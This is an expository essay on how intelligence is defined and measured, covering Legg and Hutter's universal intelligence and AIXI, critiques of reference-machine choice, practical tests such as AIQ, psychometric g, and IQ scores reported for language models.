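Chollet's formula depends on a range of tasks that someone has to choose. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. They defined what they called universal intelligence by turning each phrase of their informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into mathematics.

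### From the sentence to the formula

In each cycle of interaction, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. In the coin-guessing game, the observation is how the coins landed, the reward is the money won and the action is the next guess. An agent, written π, is any rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. It could be a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment, written μ, is a rule of the same kind for the next observation and reward.

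Legg and Hutter use rewards in place of a built-in goal, as experimenters do with rats, because an agent with a built-in goal could pursue only that one. The agent always tries to get more reward, but one environment may reward winning at chess and another escaping from a maze. The agent has to find out what is rewarded as well as how to do it.

Legg and Hutter formalise "ability to achieve" as expected total reward, but which agent has the higher total can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle. Another explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 the second is ahead, with 936 to about 900. Researchers usually deal with this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. An agent that discounts by 5% per cycle plans only about 20 cycles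 ahead, and for any fixed rate, some task requires planning further than the agent does. Legg and Hutter instead consider only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. One environment might give up to 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second and so on, while another might give nothing until the thousandth, so the importance of speed depends on the environment.

The "wide range of environments" includes every computable one, meaning that a program could calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Such an environment can still be random. For example, a very short program can state the odds of a fair coin toss, even though no program can predict the result. Legg and Hutter exclude uncomputable environments because no computer could run a test in them and most would have no structure for an agent to learn. They add that nothing in standard physics seems to require an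 uncomputable environment.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, and they explain why with a question of the kind found in IQ tests. Someone sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and has to predict the next number. Most people say 10, because the *k*th number is 2*k*. But the formula

2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48

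also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next value is 58. The data can't decide between the two. People choose 10 by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is preferable, and the test marks them right. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is in the same position, so Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for expecting simple explanations.

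They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, and each extra bit in an environment's shortest program halves its weight. The whole definition is then

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈*E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> × *V*(π, μ)

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of agent π.
- *E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and Σ means adding up over all of them.
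- *K*(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, in bits.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

The weights add up to no more than 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1.

The measure rewards good judgement even when it sometimes leads to failure. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but the man shoots anyone who says it in that round. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern might say "no" and live. The sensible player still scores higher overall, because a game with a special rule for round 13 takes a longer program to describe than one in which "yes" always pays, and so has less weight in the score.

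*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard objects more specifically, in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), that the razor is a reason to prefer short answers, whereas the programs in this formula are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. The weights can't keep rising with length, though, because infinitely many weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero. Hibbard also grants that short programs are more likely to turn up by chance, which is a reason to favour them. The formula is a sensible estimate of how well an agent would do in an unknown world that is probably simple, but it is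 less suitable for finding out how hard a problem the agent can solve.

Complexity isn't quite the same as difficulty, since a complex environment can give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter still weight environments by complexity because an agent that applies Occam's razor judges explanations of the environment rather than solutions to it.

### From random choice to AIXI

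To check that the formula gives reasonable results, Legg and Hutter compared some simple agents. A random agent scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. It still collects reward in environments that reward any behaviour, but it can't exploit patterns. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is fairly complex and so has a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments.

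Both rank below a very basic learner, which keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. It picks the action with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This lets it exploit some regularity in a huge number of environments, including simple ones in which Deep Blue would fail.

The basic learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time. The best strategy is to alternate between "up" and "down", but the basic learner ignores its own previous action, so it can't discover this. A learner whose table covers the last two cycles can, and it can also learn whatever the basic learner can, so it ranks higher. This second learner does poorly on a playground slide, where the agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none, and sliding down gives sixteen times the reward of resting. Because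 it looks only at the next reward, it stays at the bottom except when it climbs by accident. An agent that plans two steps ahead chooses to climb, and it ranks higher still.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter described in 2000, ranks highest on this measure. It considers every computable environment it might be in, starting with the weights 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> and adjusting them as observations come in. It then works out every possible future and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Even if one could, there would be far too many futures to examine.

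AIXI ranks first because it plans with the same weights that the formula uses to score it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that an agent gets the maximum score exactly when it makes the best possible decisions according to the measure's probabilities. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI, so AIXI's first place is not independent evidence that the measure is right. They can, however, offer a proof that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent could do so.

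Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score on their measure. Much of the human brain specialises in processing information from the human senses, so they wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, still uses the idea of a scale that ends in AIXI. It describes a continuum of machine intelligence from human-level AGI through superintelligence to "Universal AI", the subject of Hutter's theory. Such a scale can be useful even if nobody can build its endpoint, but the order of the agents along it shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure.

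### Three environments and two machines

A toy case with three environments shows the problem. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in environment C and nothing in the other two, while a generalist earns 0.5 in all three.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 ≈ 0.031 | 0 | 0.5 |
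| C | 10 bits | 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.079** |

The generalist scores about 80 times as much. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. If a different machine makes C the 3-bit environment and A the 10-bit one, the specialist's total rises to 0.125 while the generalist's stays at 0.079, so the specialist now leads even though neither agent has changed.

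Real programming languages differ in this way. A language designed for handling lists has short programs for environments made of lists, and one designed for logic has short programs for environments with logical rules. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess would be one of the simplest environments.

Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first receives a translation program, so switching machines increases any complexity by at most the length of that program. An extra hundred bits hardly matter for a string whose complexity is a billion bits. But the formula puts complexity in an exponent, so a hundred bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a new machine could change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents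 as long as the machine was simple.

### How to rig the measure

Hibbard proved that the definition allows much larger distortions. For any environment, such as chess, there is a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and needs a program starting with eleven 0s to run anything else. This machine is universal because it can still run every environment. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together weigh less than 1/1,000. An agent that earns full reward at chess and nothing elsewhere scores 0.5, while one that earns nothing at chess and full reward everywhere else scores less than 0.001.

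Another agent can outscore even AIXI if the reference machine changes. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of everything AIXI might do in its first *n* cycles. During those cycles, the environment gives AIXI no reward and a chosen rival full reward. If a new reference machine gives this environment half the total weight, and most of the reward is available early, the rival can outscore AIXI. This is possible only because AIXI still plans with the old machine's weights.

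Hutter himself published the most damaging results, with Jan Leike, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). They start with AIXI's behaviour. AIXI's weights are a *prior*, its beliefs before it has seen anything, and they construct one that they call dogmatic. They choose any strategy that a program could follow, such as doing nothing, and imagine a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows it but gives zero reward for ever after the first deviation. The dogmatic prior gives this world most of the weight.

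Suppose the punishing world starts with 100 times the combined weight of all the other worlds. Deviating has only a 1 in 101 chance of earning any reward, so AIXI expects at most about 1% of the maximum reward from it. If AIXI expects 2% from doing nothing, it does nothing. It never finds out that it was wrong, because both kinds of world look the same to an agent that obeys. Similarly, someone who believes that leaving the house is instantly fatal will never collect the evidence that it isn't. In a task that rewards predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, such a prior can make AIXI stick to a strategy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing.

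Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for agents with a fixed lifespan. They use a machine whose programs must all begin with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and all scramblings have equal weight. The agent's actions therefore make no difference to its expected reward, so all agents tie for the highest score.

Three conclusions follow for universal intelligence:

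- For any reference machine, there is a version of AIXI, built on another machine, that scores as close to the minimum as anyone likes.
- For any version of AIXI, there is a machine by whose weights it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1. Its first action leads to zero reward for ever in a heavily weighted environment where any other first action leads to full reward.
- For any strategy that a program can follow, including doing nothing, there is a machine by whose weights it scores almost the maximum.

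Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any strategy, however foolish, and any supposedly better one, some computable environment gives the first full reward and penalises the second. As discussed earlier, a system that can do everything another can and more seems broader under any division into domains, but no system meets that condition across all computable environments. The measure therefore needs weights to rank agents, and those weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

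### What defenders can say

Leike and Hutter accept the objection that the rigged machines are unnatural choices, but defining what makes a machine natural has proved hard. Markus Müller tried to find out which machines are simplest, on average, for the others to imitate. He looked for a stable set of weights for the machines themselves and proved that none exists. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. This only moves the choice to the standard machine, and it can still admit rigged machines. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic machine with a threshold of one part in a thousand needs only ten extra bits to imitate the normal one. The number of extra bits the normal machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one depends partly on how complicated the favoured strategy is, and "do nothing" is among the simplest strategies.

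Defenders can also change the agent. AIXI falls into these traps because it doesn't explore enough to correct a bad prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that better exploration eases the problem. One method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Another exploring agent, BayesExp, comes close to the best possible performance on average over time, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by entering a trap, because even a terrible result is the best available once it can't escape. Improving the agent also doesn't fix the intelligence measure, which still needs weights.

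A third reply is to let agents practise before the test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, expect that AIXI would do well on any machine if it could first train on samples from that machine's environments. Such training would make comparisons of very powerful learners fairer. For more limited agents, they accept that the choice of machine matters.

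The last option is to accept that the measure is relative. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Universal intelligence is then a family of measures, one for each reference machine, so anyone who reports a score has to name the machine. The measure is still far more exact than the informal definition. Legg and Hutter claimed that it avoids defining intelligence by the standards of any culture or species, but their further claim that it depends on no subjective criteria is too strong.

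### Turning the definition into a test

Legg and Hutter meant the formula as a definition of intelligence, not a test for it. They compared it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many common ones. If randomness were defined as passing those checks, someone could design a sequence that passed them all despite following an obvious rule. Legg and Hutter preferred to define the ideal and then look for better tests of it.

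Legg and Veness built a practical approximation of universal intelligence, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments by writing random programs in BF, a language with eight commands. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being generated, so simple environments appear more often without anyone having to calculate a Kolmogorov complexity. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

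They tested each of the simpler agents on 10,000 samples. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest. Next came an agent that learned the average reward for each action but ignored its observations, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI, scored highest. It did relatively worse in shorter trials because it learned slowly, and its score rose when it did more planning.

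The order stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols BF could use or swapped the places of reward and observation. They offered this as evidence against Hibbard's worry, adding that BF was the first and only reference machine they had tried. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since making small changes to one language is a much weaker test than switching to a very different one.

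Legg and Veness also mention an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in small environments with random transitions between three, six or nine states. They suspect that the environments' random structure suited algorithms better than people. If so, a test that is neutral between all computable worlds may reward abilities of little use in this one. Hibbard had recommended moving away from neutrality for a similar reason. He proved that if all worlds that have a given number of states and never return to the same state count equally, every agent gets the same score, much as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest. He proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, because people describe the physical world largely in numbers. Upper and lower limits on program length would stop a few tiny programs from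 dominating.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, designed tests that could work with only a few environments. They required every environment to react promptly to the agent, to distinguish good agents from bad ones and to offer no advantage on average to an agent that does nothing clever. They gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. One version of the test adjusts its difficulty to the agent's performance. The tester can stop it at any time and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate with longer testing. With this version, the tester also doesn't have to decide in advance how much simple and complex environments should count.

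Hernández-Orallo had already helped create the C-test in 1998, in which people or machines continue sequences of letters. The sequence *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*. The sequence *a, a, z, c, y, e, x*, which interleaves two simpler ones, has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*. These numbers come from Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and which, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, a computer can calculate. But the calculation was slow, and for a program 15 symbols long it meant running more than two trillion others. Legg and Veness also objected that a test in which the test-taker cannot act on the environment leaves out exploration.

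*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) presents a new version with a different kind of reference machine, a language model whose programs are prompts in ordinary language. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro. A minimal machine would need a long program to continue it, but the prompt "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough for a language model with some knowledge of geography.

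The difficulty of a problem depends on how improbable the best prompt is under the model, given the start of the sequence, and on how many tokens the model then needs to work out the answer. A probability of one in a million contributes about 20 bits, and 1,024 tokens add another 10, for a total of 30. The test also excludes ambiguous problems, in which about equally simple rules give different answers. For example, *a, b, b, c, c* could continue with *c*, if each letter appears as many times as its place in the alphabet, or with *d*, if every letter after *a* appears twice.

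Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. They did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79 (−1 would mean that performance always fell as difficulty rose). This result required only a 14-billion-parameter reference model, far weaker than the best models it was used to test. Because the tester starts with the pattern and generates the sequence from it, the tester can create problems that no one can yet solve. The checked problems still extended about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model, GPT5Sol.

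This is a good answer to the objection that the reference machine is arbitrary, but not to the objection that it is biased, because the machine deliberately includes knowledge of human culture. An alien that had never heard of Italy would find the geography problem very hard, so the test, like ARC, lacks the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) abandons neutrality more directly. It calls universal intelligence practically uncomputable and replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of individually weighted tasks. This produces a usable score, but someone again has to choose the tasks.

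### Universal intelligence and efficient cross-domain optimisation

MIRI's essay presented efficient cross-domain optimisation as Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition with efficiency added. The sentence allows that reading, but Legg and Hutter's formula differs from Yudkowsky's definition in other ways.

Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal from outside, as a reward, whereas Yudkowsky judges an agent by its own preferences. Leike and Hutter describe a "twin sister" of AIXI that always tries to get as little reward as possible. It has the lowest possible universal intelligence, although finding the worst action is just as hard as finding the best. By Yudkowsky's definition the two are equally intelligent, because each is equally good at getting what it prefers. A person who finds a test boring and presses buttons to make a pretty pattern would also get a low score on Legg and Hutter's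 measure, even if the pattern were brilliant. Their approach has the practical advantage that nobody has to work out what an agent wants. But somebody other than the agent has to control the reward, because, as Legg and Hutter admit, a perfect agent that controlled it could simply give itself the maximum for ever.

Legg and Hutter's measure also scores success differently from Yudkowsky's. Suppose a lock has 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, about a million, and opening it earns a reward of 0.01. Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent that opens it 0.01 times the environment's weight. Yudkowsky's formula gives it 20 bits, if the baseline is one random guess. In another environment, there are two buttons and both pay a reward of 1. Every agent that presses a button gets the maximum score for that environment under Legg and Hutter's measure, but zero bits under Yudkowsky's, because a random choice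 would have done as well. Unlike bits, average reward shows how much better one result is than another, but it doesn't show how hard the result was to get. It also doesn't require imagining the world without the agent.

Universal intelligence assigns every environment a fixed weight once someone has chosen the reference machine, while efficient cross-domain optimisation assigns no weights. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) observes that any such set of weights assumes that performance in different environments can be measured on one scale. Someone who doubts this may prefer Yudkowsky's version because it can leave two agents unranked when each is better at different things, though this means it often gives no answer about which agent is more intelligent.

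Finally, Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for computing resources, which they thought didn't belong in a definition. A result from Leike and Hutter shows that a program could therefore score close to AIXI by storing AIXI's actions for every possible history up to some point and then repeating a single action for ever. With a large enough table of stored actions, the gap could be made as small as anyone liked, because little reward would remain after that point. The table would be unimaginably large, but the formula would penalise this only if it included a requirement of efficiency.

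### Putting the two together

Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, proposed a measure in 2010 that already combines parts of both. *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, given probability distributions over goals and environments. These distributions can reflect the world that people and practical AI systems deal with, so an agent doesn't lose much for being bad at strange problems that never come up. A second measure, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", adjusts this ability for the computation the agent used. Goertzel also defined a degree of generality, which would distinguish a narrow system from a general one even if the narrow system scored high.

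In a footnote to MIRI's essay, Muehlhauser proposed measuring optimisation power across a standard, weighted set of preferences and environments, with a penalty for resource use. He also pointed to Goertzel's efficient version of Legg and Hutter's definition.

| | Goals | Success | Weights | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward from the environment | Expected total reward | Simplicity, on a chosen machine | Not counted |
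| Yudkowsky | The agent's own preferences | Bits of improbability | None stated | Counted, with no agreed formula |
| Goertzel's efficient version | A distribution of goals | Achievement of those goals | A distribution of environments | Adjusts for computation |
| Muehlhauser's sketch | A standard distribution of preferences | Optimisation power | What people care about | A penalty of unspecified size |

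The choice of penalty could change the ranking. Suppose agent A averages 10 bits across the standard problems and uses 2 units of computing, while B averages 14 bits and uses 10 units. If researchers divide bits by units, A wins by 5 to 1.4. If they subtract a tenth of a bit per unit, B wins by 13 to 9.8. If they subtract a whole bit per unit, A wins again, by 8 to 4. Researchers would therefore have to agree on how to penalise computing as well as on the goals and environments. If they measured success in bits, they would also have to agree on a baseline for every environment.

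Standard preferences create a further difficulty for anyone who shares Yudkowsky's aims. An agent may not want the things on the list, so a low score could mean either that it couldn't achieve them or that it didn't try. Testers can mostly avoid this problem with a machine that takes instructions by telling it what to pursue, but they still have to offer rewards to an animal or an uncooperative machine.

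Goertzel later moved away from a single score. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes intelligence as an open-ended phenomenon that no number or list of numbers fully captures. Skill at achieving goals is one aspect that researchers can measure, and Goertzel lists joy, growth and choice as others.

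## Intelligence as what mental tests measure

Legg and Hutter defined universal intelligence exactly, but nobody can calculate it. Psychologists, by contrast, can measure a person's IQ in an hour or two and expect almost the same score a month later, but after more than a century they still disagree about what the score measures.

Psychometric definitions start from a pattern that the English psychologist Charles Spearman described in 1904: people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. For example, someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at continuing number series or copying a pattern with coloured blocks.

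### How psychologists find *g*

A correlation shows how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. In an invented example, a large group of people takes four tests:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Block patterns | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
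| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Block patterns | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. Factor analysis is a way of looking for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that could account for such a table. Here one factor is enough. Each test gets a loading, which is its correlation with the factor: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for block patterns and 0.5 for digit memory. Multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them, so the correlation between vocabulary and number series is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

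This common factor is *g*. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with *g*, which is 64% for vocabulary and 25% for digit memory. The rest comes from luck and from abilities specific to that test. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the strongest single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in real sets of tests.

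In real tables, some tests correlate with each other more than *g* alone would predict, as two vocabulary tests do. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model accounts for this by arranging abilities in three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned), memory and processing speed. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of unrelated words. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades.

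To calculate an IQ, psychologists combine a person's scores on several subtests and compare the result with those of other people of about the same age. According to Boring, adding up many different tests would make the special abilities cancel out, leaving the common factor. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and a score of 130 is higher than about 98% of people's. An IQ gives a person's place among other people rather than an amount of anything, so someone with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

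### A common cause or a summary

Krakauer separates the statistical pattern of *g*, which few psychologists dispute, from the claim that a single thing in people's heads produces it. Spearman thought this thing was mental energy, and Arthur Jensen, a later defender of *g*, thought it was the speed or efficiency of the nervous system.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the pattern doesn't require a single cause. Suppose the mind contains 10,000 small, independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. The vocabulary test uses 6,400 and the number series 4,900, so they have about 3,136 in common. If a person's score is the sum of how well the relevant elements work, the correlation between the two tests is

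3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56,

the same as in the table. If block patterns use 3,600 elements and digit memory 2,500, the other correlations match too. Nobody could tell from the table whether one cause or thousands of overlapping ones had produced it.

Other psychologists think that abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well learns more words and follows explanations in mathematics more easily. After some years, abilities that began independently will correlate. On views like these, *g* summarises abilities without causing them, as a stock-market index summarises share prices.

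Defenders of *g* point out that the *g* factors extracted from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95. This is good evidence that *g* doesn't depend on one psychologist's choice of puzzles, but weaker evidence for a single cause, because Thomson's theory also predicts this if each set of tests draws on a wide enough sample of the elements.

Someone who only wants to predict children's exam results can ignore this dispute, but it matters much more for machines. If the correlations come from the way human brains grow, there is no particular reason to expect them in a computer program.

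### What IQ predicts

The best argument for mental tests is that their scores are consistent and correlate with school grades. None of the other definitions of intelligence in this dispute has a comparable record. Good IQ tests have a reliability of around 0.95, which is roughly the correlation to expect if the same people took two equivalent versions. Scores are also stable over decades. Ian Deary and colleagues retested 101 Scots at age 77 with the same test they had taken in 1932, at age 11, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.63. In a 2015 meta-analysis covering more than 100,000 school students, Bettina Roth and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.54 between intelligence and grades.

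The figures for work are more controversial. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general mental ability had a correlation of 0.51 with job performance, which was the standard figure for two decades. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022, and in a later meta-analysis of studies from this century they found 0.22. A correlation of 0.51 accounts for 26% of the variation in performance, and one of 0.22 accounts for 5%.

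Much of the disagreement is about a statistical correction. Employers can observe the job performance only of people they have hired. If a company hires nobody with a low score, its employees' scores will be similar, and the test will seem to predict performance less well than it would among all applicants. Height is likewise a weaker predictor of basketball ability among professional players than among people in general. Schmidt and Hunter made a large correction for this. Sackett and colleagues objected that most of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the employer hadn't chosen by that test, so a large correction wasn't justified. In-Sue Oh and other critics replied that employers still select people in ways related to their test scores, and that leaving out the correction underestimates how well the tests predict performance.

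A correlation of 0.22 can be useful to a company that hires thousands of people, but it is only modest evidence that an IQ test measures how well people get results in the world, which is closer to what Yudkowsky means by intelligence.

IQ scores are also hard to compare between populations. Chen discusses the Flynn effect, a rise in average test performance of 5 to 25 points per generation. If the rise is 15 points, the same answers that scored 100 by the old standard will score 85 by the new one. Many scholars doubt that people's intelligence has increased that much. A test can therefore rank people within one generation well and still be misleading about the difference between generations, even though both have the same kind of brain.

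### Giving the tests to machines

Yudkowsky made this point with his joke about the Wright brothers. His pigeon-based "Fly-Q" test included wingspan and manoeuvrability. It might predict quite well which of two pigeons flies better. But an aircraft could have a larger wingspan than any pigeon and still be unable to take off. An aircraft that crossed the Atlantic would do badly at landing on a window ledge. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he adds that all the evidence on the labour-market value of IQ comes from differences among humans, and asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund.

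Human norms can also hide progress. Chen points out that raising an AI's score from 50 to 55 might take a significant improvement, even though it looks small on a scale designed for people. Some researchers have suggested separate IQ tests for machines, with machine norms. A score of 100 would then mean different things for a person and a program, so nobody could use the scores to compare them.

A more serious problem is that a test samples only some of what someone can do. Psychologists can draw conclusions about the rest because abilities are correlated among people. A girl who can multiply ten-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other things too, whereas a pocket calculator that can do the same multiplication is not. Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes tasks as measuring instruments and abilities as constructs, the unobserved qualities that the instruments are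 supposed to measure. A puzzle that measures an ability well in people may measure it poorly in programs.

In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe presented a program of fewer than 1,000 lines that scored close to the human average on a range of IQ tests but could do nothing else. Modern models can gain an unintended advantage on a test from their training data. Chen imagines two AI agents, one of which has seen material related to the test during training. That agent may score higher even if the other is better at everything else, and training data are now so large that it is very hard to check them for such material.

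Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski made the opposite proposal to Yudkowsky's in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, also published in 2003. They wanted to define AI as the attempt to build systems that perform well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They called this Psychometric AI, and began with a robot that solved the block-pattern puzzles from a standard IQ test. Because a system must do well on every test, Sanghi and Dowe's program wouldn't qualify, and neither would a calculator. Wang has objected that developers might still train a separate system for each subtest. That is a real danger with a fixed list of tests, but training this way becomes harder as psychologists add tests that the developers haven't seen.

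In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to try their systems on IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo gave a more sympathetic reply than Yudkowsky's in *IQ Tests Are Not for Machines, Yet* (2012). They agreed that the thinking behind such tests is a better guide to machine intelligence than chess or the Turing test, but objected that fairly simple programs could already pass some of the tests and that the tests rely on assumptions about who is taking them. They preferred tests with a mathematical definition of what they measure, such as Hernández-Orallo's letter sequences.

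Today's models can attempt almost any written test, so people have tried the experiment many times. The website Tracking AI gives models a public test from Mensa Norway. According to Bug's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), it consists of 35 visual puzzles, which Tracking AI describes in words for models that aren't using images. If a model refuses to answer, Tracking AI may ask up to ten times. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists the scores for April 2026, which include several models in both versions:

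| | IQ with puzzles in words | IQ with images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT 5.3 | 136 | 109 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude-4.6 Opus | 130 | 82 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

If intelligence is what mental tests measure, GPT 5.4 Pro is more intelligent than 99.9% of people or less intelligent than about 96% of them, depending on the test's format. If a person's results varied this much, a psychologist would suspect bad eyesight or a scoring error before drawing any conclusion about intelligence.

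Tracking AI also has a set of unpublished questions, which are less likely to be in models' training data. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored 136 on these questions in July 2026 and Claude 5 Fable scored 130. GPT-5.6 was the first model to score above 130 on the private set, although several had done so on the public one by April. Models may have passed 130 sooner on the public set because its questions were in their training data, or just because the private questions are harder. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes a project that estimates IQs for more than 50 models and plots them on a bell curve. Some business users found this helpful for choosing a model, while critics called the framework misleading.

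### Looking for a common factor in language models

Researchers can avoid human norms by applying Spearman's method afresh to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test, then checking whether the scores correlate. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an early attempt, analysed 29 models and found three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) rather than one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension explained the most shared variation, 33%, and correlated with the other two factors at 0.43 and 0.51.

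Later studies found one dominant factor:

| | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, allowing for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

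These percentages are higher than the usual 40–60% for people, but that doesn't make *g* more real in machines. If psychologists tested children aged 4 to 14 together without allowing for age, they would also find very strong correlations between tests, because the older children would do better on all of them. Krakauer's sample has the same problem, since newer models beat older ones on nearly every benchmark. When Krakauer subtracts the average improvement over time, the main factor's share falls from 90% to 77%. The models also learn from much of the same text, and developers improve them with particular benchmarks in mind.

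*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* concludes from its result that the benchmarks may simply be too similar, and recommends testing more basic and distinct abilities.

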